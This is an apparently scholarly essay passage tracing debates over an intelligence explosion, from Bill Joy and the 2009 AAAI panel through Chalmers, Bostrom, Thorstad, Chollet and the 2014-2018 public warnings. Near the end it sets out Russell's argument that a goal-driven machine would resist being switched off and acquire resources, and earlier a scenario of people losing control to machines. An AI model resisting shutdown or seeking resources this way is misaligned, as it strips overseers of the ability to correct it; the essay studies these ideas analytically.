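Bill Joy, who co-founded Sun Microsystems and wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast and was horrified by it. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he wrote that his unease began with a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998.

His main argument concerned self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or an intelligent robot might make copies of itself, and a small group might need only knowledge to build one. Joy also discussed a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he had found in Kurzweil's book. It describes people gradually letting machines make their decisions because the machines' decisions are better, until society is too complicated for people to run and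 switching the machines off would be suicide. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and insane but saw merit in the passage. In this scenario people lose control without any machine resisting them, so the objection that machines have no desires does not apply.

Joy thought computers powerful enough for intelligent robots would exist by 2030. He had expected progress in chips to reach physical limits around 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He admitted that he had never felt he was making an intelligent machine when he designed software, so his forecast rested on hardware alone. He was pessimistic because long experience had taught him how unreliable complicated systems are.

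Joy called for "relinquishment", asking researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the right response. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring earlier work that any scientist entering a controversial field should have read.

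The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught twenty-year-old who had not attended university, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to hasten the singularity by building a benevolent self-improving machine. He came to think that a machine with the wrong goals was more likely, and the institute began to specialise in warning about the singularity. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

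From 2006 the institute also ran conferences called Singularity Summits. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of technological enthusiasm, watched Kurzweil close the first day of the 2009 summit. Kurzweil was the only speaker to overrun, and he seemed to the reporter like a king giving judgment after a play. The reporter complained that he answered common misconceptions and avoided his best critics. In the summer of 2009, Singularity University, which Kurzweil had founded with the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, began its first courses in California. Despite its name, it was a training programme for entrepreneurs and executives.

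### The AI researchers reply

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), decided that the field had to make a statement. In 2008 he convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The list does not include Vinge, Kurzweil or anyone from the Singularity Institute. Nineteen panel members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of gene-splicing in 1975.

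Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and drawing attention to nearer problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for machines' mistakes. It also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do.

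The interim report is better evidence of what these researchers believed than of whether they were right, because it refers to the "rationale" for their comfort without setting it out. The panel was also judging the likelihood of an "intelligence explosion" when some members thought the term needed a better definition. The panel's expertise was in what AI systems of the time could do, and the field's slow progress there gave its members good reason for doubt.

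The panel was not unanimous either. One member, David McAllester, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that recursive self-improvement, which he called the "AI chain reaction", would definitely happen eventually and might happen within a couple of decades. Fortnow reported this in a 2009 blog post, *The Singularity*.

Press coverage gave the public a different impression from the report. On 25 July 2009, before the interim report appeared, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI. Several paragraphs later, it reported that the group had generally discounted the idea of centralised superintelligences and was more worried about criminals, jobs and robots that kill. Mitchell told the paper that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had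 made him want to speak out about the collection of personal data.

Selman later recalled that the panel saw no urgent need for action, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. About five years afterwards, he reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He said this was mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear, which the field had not predicted.

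### Prophecy and truth

Horvitz also told the newspaper that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Protestants that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. The comparison already existed as a joke, "the Rapture for nerds", which SF Encyclopedia traces to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*.

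The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western enthusiasm for technology grew out of a medieval Christian hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. He traced that hope from monasteries to nuclear weapons, space travel and AI, and thought it had led engineers to neglect ordinary human needs.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, in his article "Apocalyptic AI" (2008). In both he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a new one, where they will live for ever in better bodies. For his 2010 book of the same name, he also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers and studied users of the online virtual world Second Life. He argued that such promises help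 win prestige and funding for research.

Much in the texts supports Geraci. Vinge ended his 1993 essay by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it outgrows our understanding, and Kurzweil wrote that superhuman intelligences would seem to be humanity's "transcendent servants". But Geraci chose the popular books where the likeness to religion is strongest. It is weaker in Good's 1965 paper, which contains no promise of eternal life, and in Vinge's account of how the singularity might not happen.

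A claim can resemble prophecy and still be true. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities and a better civilisation follows. The physicist Leo Szilard had read it before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but its apocalyptic plot had no bearing on whether uranium would sustain such a reaction.

A forecast's emotional appeal affects how much weight to give the people who believe it. If they find it so consoling or thrilling that they would make it whether or not it was true, their making it is no evidence for or against it, and the arguments have to be judged separately. This caution applies most to forecasts of immortality and of a happy merging with machines, which many people want. It is harder to apply to Joy, who wanted his conclusion to be wrong, although frightening prophecies attract believers too.

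Sceptics can have similar convictions. After reporting McAllester's views, Fortnow wrote, without giving an argument, that people have self-awareness and reasoning that no machine could match, so the singularity would never come. The first commenter compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could synthesise an organic compound.

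## The intelligence explosion argument and why critics call it speculative, 2010–2025

David Chalmers, the philosopher who argues that other materials could emulate the brain, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in 2010. He thought that academics had neglected the subject, perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor". He admitted that his own discussion would be speculative too, but he thought that writing out Good's 1965 argument as premises would let opponents see exactly what they had to deny.

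### The argument as premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after.
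3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his version is much slower than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

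For the first premise, Chalmers argued that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how the first human-level machine is made, because some methods of making intelligence do not improve with practice. Better sex does not produce cleverer babies, as he put it, and a more accurate simulation of a brain only gives you the same brain. But programmers can improve almost any program, and he expected the same to be true of a machine that had learned from data.

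The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing intelligent machines rises in at least the same proportion. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence.

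Chalmers also listed reasons an intelligence explosion might not happen. There might be a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Each generation of machines might improve less than the last. Machines might become much better at programming without becoming better at anything else that matters to people. War, a shortage of resources or a deliberate decision might also stop the process.

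He thought the most likely of these obstacles was a deliberate decision to stop, which the machines might make themselves if they saw that creating successors was against their interests. He was less sure that governments would decide to stop. When the question came up at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block such research, because a foreign power would then succeed first.

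Twenty-six commentaries on the paper followed. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, which he considered the most promising target.

### Bostrom on speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how fast the last step would be. His most thorough critic, the Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarises the answer as an equation:

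rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement to the system takes. Bostrom called a rise to superintelligence "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and he argued that it would very probably be fast or moderate.

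If the machine's design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and resistance stays the same, the equation gives exponential growth. Bostrom's faster case also assumes that resistance falls, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. He based this assumption on the history of computing, supposing that capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Constant effort can sustain that rate only if resistance falls as capacity rises.

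If the machine joins in the design work, starting with as much effort as all its human designers combined, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and nearly quadruples in a year. It reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when the equation gives infinity.

### A model of the feedback loop

A simpler model shows which assumption produces this result. Let E be the total research done to date, and let capability be the amount of research the AI can do in a month. Suppose capability is proportional to E to the power r. Doubling E then multiplies capability by 2 if r is 1, by about 1.4 if r is 0.5, and by about 2.8 if r is 1.5.

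If AI does all the research, the research total grows at a rate proportional to capability:

dE/dt = k × E^r

After E has doubled, the next doubling requires twice as much research, but research is going 2^r times as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 12 months, the model gives:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
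| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | Infinitely many doublings in about 41 months |

The 41 months is the sum of an endless series in which each term is 0.71 times the last, or 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71). Capability can't actually become infinite, so the figure only shows roughly when the model must break down. When r is 0.5, capability rises by the same amount every year and reaches about five times its original level after a decade.

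Even steady exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner unimaginably rich.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made a much stronger assumption in 1985. He supposed that each doubling of processor speed takes the designers the same amount of working time, which implies that new ideas never get harder to find. If the designers run on the processors and the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years.

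### Experiments, chips and delays

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. Suppose that doubling both doubles the rate of research, but doubling the thinking alone multiplies it by only 1.4. With a fixed stock of chips, the exponent in the equation then falls from r to half of r. An r of 1.5 becomes 0.75, and the doublings take 12, 14, 17 and 20 months. Because each doubling takes longer than the last, there is no explosion unless r is above 2. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power that cannot be reduced, research runs at a constant rate and the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

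Yudkowsky put a number on this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but whose computers did not, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, which would still be enormous. But if the same relationship held at every scale, an explosion would require r to be above about 1.8, so his guess raises the threshold even though he believes in the explosion.

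The stock of chips need not stay fixed. AI systems could design better chips or earn the money to buy more, which would restore the feedback, but only as fast as factories can make the chips.

Delays have a different effect. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because developers need that long to train and test a new model. The doublings then take 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 and 3 months, and 3 months each from then on. After about 43 months, capability is some 250 times its starting level. The delay keeps capability from becoming infinite in the model, but the growth is still fast enough to be called an explosion.

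r may also change as research goes on. If it is 1.5 for the first four doublings and 0.5 afterwards, the doublings shorten from 12 months to 4.2 and then lengthen to 12 again. After about five years capability is 256 times its original level, and progress is slowing. Whether that counts as an intelligence explosion depends on how far above people a machine must be to count as superintelligent.

### Diminishing returns and missing evidence

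Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is measurable and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claims about growth, and says it "should be uncontroversial" that they are false. For machines to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, rapid growth must continue through many orders of magnitude, and he thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence. As a caution, he cites researchers who in 1960 fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at about 11 billion around 2100.

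Defenders had offered thin evidence. Chalmers argued that there was only a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design "nothing of importance". Thorstad replied that this is one observation, from a time when computing still had easy discoveries left, and cannot show that returns stay high over many generations of machines. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

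Bostrom's historical claim is also weak, because effort on computer chips was far from constant. An economic study that Thorstad cites found that the research effort needed to keep up the regular doubling of transistors rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom also suggested that a machine might leap ahead by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad doubted this, and he was right to the extent that language models have since learned from comparable amounts of text and improved greatly without suddenly becoming superintelligent.

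Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. For example, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new medicines approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

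The best reply is that an explosion can happen even as ideas become harder to find. In the growth model, the percentage gain from each extra unit of research falls as E rises, whatever the value of r, but growth still accelerates if r is above 1. Thorstad's own example illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. In the model, effort per doubling rises in proportion to E, so r is about 5.

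This does not prove that an intelligence explosion would occur. The figure is for transistors, the gains also depended on heavy investment in factories, and the value for AI software could be much lower. Thorstad notes that several defenders include diminishing returns in their models. He presents diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, and the dispute is then about the size of r.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasts. This is partly due to the choice of scale. In the standard chess rating system, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. But Thorstad is right that hardware is a poor measure of intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in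 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

He also points out that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Some physical limits are also close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky replies that a limit can still be very high, as a supernova is not infinitely hot either. A limit is reassuring only if it is near the human level, and Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. That reply works better against ultimate limits than against bottlenecks, which can appear at any level and may take years to remove.

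None of Thorstad's five reasons depended on the limits of 2024 AI systems, so better systems have not refuted them. He also concludes that slower growth would give people more time to react and rival projects more time to catch up, so anyone who predicts that machines will seize control has more to explain.

### Improving at tasks and improving at improvement

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years and said that many of his colleagues did too. But he doubted that this would lead to runaway growth in the machines' intelligence.

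His first argument, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog which thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. One reply in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) is that a machine might also have better ways of representing problems, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. The starting point also matters. A faster dog still has only a dog's thoughts, but the explosion argument begins with a machine that can already do AI research, so speeding it up produces more AI research.

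Walsh next asked why the human level should be a tipping point, since science has repeatedly found that people are less special than they supposed. Defenders answer that humans are the first creatures able to design intelligence. Walsh objected that this assumes what they need to prove, because people might be clever enough to build a machine that is still not clever enough to start a runaway process. His objection is fair, but the growth model does not need a threshold at the human level. It depends on the share of the research that machines do, which can rise gradually. Chalmers also allowed that the process might begin below the human level.

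The physicist Eric Chaisson also denied that there would be a sudden break. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that he accepted accelerating change and even superintelligence as the next evolutionary step. But he argued that a single physical measure, the rate of energy flow per unit of mass, connects galaxies, living things and aeroplanes in one continuous development. However, a development that is continuous on a cosmic scale can still overwhelm a society within a few years.

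Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. A system that learns to recognise speech does not improve its method of learning by doing so. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, had advanced greatly by 2016, but people had made all the improvements to it. He compared this with people, who find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general.

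Part of this objection is out of date, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. The rest still holds, because writing code on request is different from inventing a better learning method.

Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. If a problem takes 2^n steps for n items, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But people face the same mathematical limits and have still designed better computers. A machine does not have to solve intractable problems to outperform us, and Walsh acknowledged that much of AI consists of finding rough solutions that work in practice.

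Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) answered all six of Walsh's arguments. He had published similar arguments a year before Walsh, along with the evidence on the other side, and he leaned towards thinking a singularity would happen. Two people can therefore agree on a list of obstacles and still disagree about the outcome, because the list doesn't show how large each obstacle is.

### Minds and their surroundings

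In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, environment and culture, so improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, that children who grow up without human company never develop normal abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power. He concluded that civilisation as a whole, with its books and computers, improves intelligence, and that no individual mind could do so alone.

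Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads again. In our world, past throws help predict the next one, so a method that learns from them will soon outperform one that does not. A person does better still by noticing that a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. He concluded that some minds are more general than others in the world we live in.

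Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to the point about high IQs. He argued that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, and that the differences between humans do not show how far intelligence can go, just as the cleverest chimpanzee gives no clue that another primate would build rockets. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself and far surpassed what people had learned over many centuries.

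Go suits Yudkowsky's argument better than most examples would, because its rules are complete and a computer can play millions of games without consulting the outside world. Nobody can learn medicine or diplomacy this way, because the answers depend on real patients and governments. AI research lies in between, since most of its experiments run on computers but take time and expensive chips. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its environment, and disputes only that it needs a lot. Whether AI research needs a lot depends largely on how much computing power each advance requires.

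Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, support one part of Chollet's case. They separate intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", their term for a more general ability to solve problems using technology and other means. They note that human intelligence has changed little, so most of the growth in what people can do must have come from elsewhere. This suggests that a clever machine without tools or institutions would achieve little. But today's machines already have access to much of what people have written and can run existing software.

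In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement real but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example was science, where he called progress linear and judged that physics advanced about as much in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950. In the growth model, linear growth in capability means an r of 0.5. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, but broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science and blamed badly run institutions. As with Kurzweil's milestones, scientific progress has no agreed unit, so a graph cannot settle the dispute.

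One of Chollet's premises in 2017 was that existing AI systems were extremely specialised, able to play Go or classify images but nothing else. In 2019 he devised a test of the ability to handle unfamiliar puzzles, which became known as ARC-AGI-1. A remark attributed to Chollet on the programmer Willison's blog describes it as the simplest possible test of this ability and says that a system which fails it can hardly adapt at all. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. This result removes the objection about specialisation, but it is little evidence of how much a machine depends on its surroundings.

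### Misjudging how far machines have come

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was mainly concerned with Chalmers's first premise. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), she asked why forecasts of human-level AI keep failing and attributed the failures to four common mistakes. She began with predictions that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020, including Elon Musk's promise of more than a million of them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the technology has advanced as forecast, but more slowly.

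The first mistake Mitchell describes, which Dreyfus had complained about in the 1960s, is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Commentators had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as such steps. They were wrong about Deep Blue and Watson, whose methods led to few other abilities. GPT-3 fits her argument less well, because larger systems of the same general kind can now write programs, prove theorems and translate.

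People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell answered that the things we do without thinking are often the hardest to reproduce, because evolution has had a very long time to perfect them. Her examples were making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking along a crowded pavement. Chatbots can now hold conversations, but household robots remain far behind them. This pattern does not count against an intelligence explosion, because AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, the sort of work that Mitchell says is comparatively easy for machines. They could automate much of that research before they can tidy a kitchen.

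The third mistake is to be misled by words. McDermott had warned programmers about this in 1976, and Mitchell extended the warning to tests. Researchers name a test "reading comprehension", a machine beats the human average, and newspapers report that computers read better than people. The machine may only have found statistical shortcuts to the right answers. This criticism still applies, because any new test score could also come from shortcuts. The best evidence against shortcuts is performance on work that nobody designed as a test, such as writing software that customers go on to use.

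Finally, Mitchell thought that researchers wrongly regard intelligence as something that happens only in the brain. Language models have weakened this objection, at least for intellectual work, because they do much of that work without bodies. A defender of Mitchell's view could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

Many of these arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* develops the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of this view. According to the paper, she rejects the idea that AI moves along a line from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. She describes "savant" systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, which means such systems never pass through the human level.

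Chalmers had anticipated a version of this objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence," using two abilities instead. The first, such as programming, must enable a system that has more of it to build systems that have still more. The second is any ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it must rise when the first rises far enough. If both conditions hold, a system that starts out skilled only in the first could set off an explosion. The weak point is the link between the two abilities. Machines might become extraordinary programmers but improve only a little at science or politics, and Chalmers called the strength of the link an open question.

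The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint about one of Chalmers's talks, which IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, has on its site. He wrote that Chalmers had repeatedly refused to define the three levels of AI in his premises. The published paper defines them by comparison with people and mice but gives no scale, so readers may disagree about whether a machine has reached the third level.

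Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, went further. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he called AGI an unscientific myth and an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The charge that AGI is unscientific has some force while executives and researchers use the term for such different things, but it has less against the feedback loop, which can be described without the term. Anyone can ask how much AI research is automated and whether the research speeds up as that share grows, and the answers could show that the loop is weak.

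Mueller's complaint that talk of AGI distracts lawmakers is separate from whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is sound. Even if the argument were sound, lawmakers could be neglecting urgent problems while they discuss AGI.

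## Warnings from famous non-specialists, 2014–2018

Until 2014 the intelligence explosion was mostly a topic for philosophers, futurists and a few AI researchers. Then, within nine months, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates each warned the public about it. AI specialists soon pointed out that none of the three did AI research. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology then at the University of Edinburgh, later studied how the warnings spread.

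### From a best-seller to the headlines

Hawking published his first warning about AI in spring 2014, when the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. He wrote the article with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI specialist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's leading textbook. *The Independent* printed it under a headline that named only Hawking. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer and became a best-seller. In August Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

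| Date | Speaker | Warning | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek | Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in history, and perhaps the last unless people learn to avoid the risks | Open |
| October 2014 | Musk | AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and governments should consider oversight | None given |
| December 2014 | Hawking | Full AI could end the human race | None given |
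| January 2015 | Gates | Machines will first do many jobs, which is good if people manage it well, and later become intelligent enough to be a concern | A few decades after they take over many jobs |

Hawking made his December remark to the BBC, which had asked about the new software that helped him to speak. He said that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This was a short version of Good's 1965 argument. Hawking did not address whether improvements get harder to find, although the argument depends on the answer. His view was less one-sided than the headlines suggested. In 2016 he helped to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, and said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

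Musk told an interviewer in 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on" developments rather than to make money.

### The open letter and Musk's money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about the long-term risks. After the meeting it published an open letter, which thousands of people eventually signed. The signatories included Hawking and Musk, but also Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

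Such different people could sign the letter because it called only for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and did not mention extinction. An attached list of research topics ranged from unemployment and the legal liability of self-driving cars to keeping control of machines more capable than people. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer believed machines would escape control, and LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0%, could sign without contradicting himself.

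A few days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research of this kind, and that summer it divided about $7 million among 37 projects. In December he and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Its founding donors together pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk. Galanos's doctoral thesis mistakenly puts Musk's backing at more than $1 billion.

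A separate open letter in July 2015 called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Hawking and Musk also signed this letter, and Toby Walsh, who published his arguments against a singularity the following year, helped to organise it. Supporting the ban did not require believing that machines would ever surpass people.

### How AI researchers answered

In May 2015 a former Microsoft manager collected researchers' views in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, said that most people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists. Michael Littman of Brown University thought it reasonable to worry about trading programs crashing the economy or power grids overreacting, but unrealistic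 to predict that computers would suddenly turn on people.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted answer at a conference in March 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. According to the reply, a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

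Whether Ng was right to wait depends on how long it will take to build dangerous machines and how long to learn to control them, and nobody in 2015 could measure either period. If the machines are forty years away, researchers can wait thirty years to start safety work that takes ten, but they need to start at once if it takes forty.

Littman had a better reason for waiting, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote. He compared designing specific safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that safety researchers, Yampolskiy among them, have already published a good deal, but this shows only that such work is possible, not that it will be useful. Their survey sorts sceptics by the kind of mistake they supposedly make, so it is more useful as a catalogue of objections than as a judgement on them. Littman's objection is weaker now because researchers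 can test safety methods on language models far more capable than anything that existed in 2015.

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that people alarmed about AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy. They assumed that a clever enough computer would develop its own goals and will, but he thought intelligence and free will were entirely different things. A blog post added the commercial argument that nobody would want to buy a self-driving car that had opinions about where to go or asked for a raise.

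Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had already answered much of this in December 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that the usual case for concern does not require a machine to "wake up" or turn malicious, and he took its main steps from Russell:

1. People give a machine a goal, but the goal may not match human values, which are very hard to specify.
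2. A sufficiently capable machine will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it to achieve the goal.
3. The harm to people is then a side effect of the machine pursuing the goal it was given.

Suppose an engineer tells such a machine to keep a factory's output as high as possible. Switching the machine off would lower output, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no wish to live. Etzioni's distinction therefore fails to answer Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on free will. But it does draw attention to an assumption in step 2, that someone will build a machine that makes plans about the wider world and carries them out. A chess program plays excellent chess but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it, because its calculations cover only the board. The commercial argument is less reassuring about machines that plan more widely, since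 customers who don't want a car with opinions may well want an assistant that completes long tasks without supervision, and companies now compete to sell one.

Muehlhauser did not think the argument proved that AI was a serious existential threat. He wrote that the technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or that governments might cooperate as they had on ozone-damaging chemicals. He also expected human-level machines later than AI scientists did.

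In 2014 Horvitz had set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University as a successor to the 2009 panel. Its first report appeared in September 2016, written by a panel of seventeen people under Peter Stone, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, and the panel thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. The report was about life in a typical North American city in 2030, so the finding covers about fourteen years. It is compatible with the view of Gates, who expected the trouble some decades after machines had taken over many jobs.

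Researchers also objected to the policies that famous non-specialists proposed. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened civilisation and needed regulation before a disaster happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that such regulation made no sense, because nobody could foresee the danger well enough to write rules for it.

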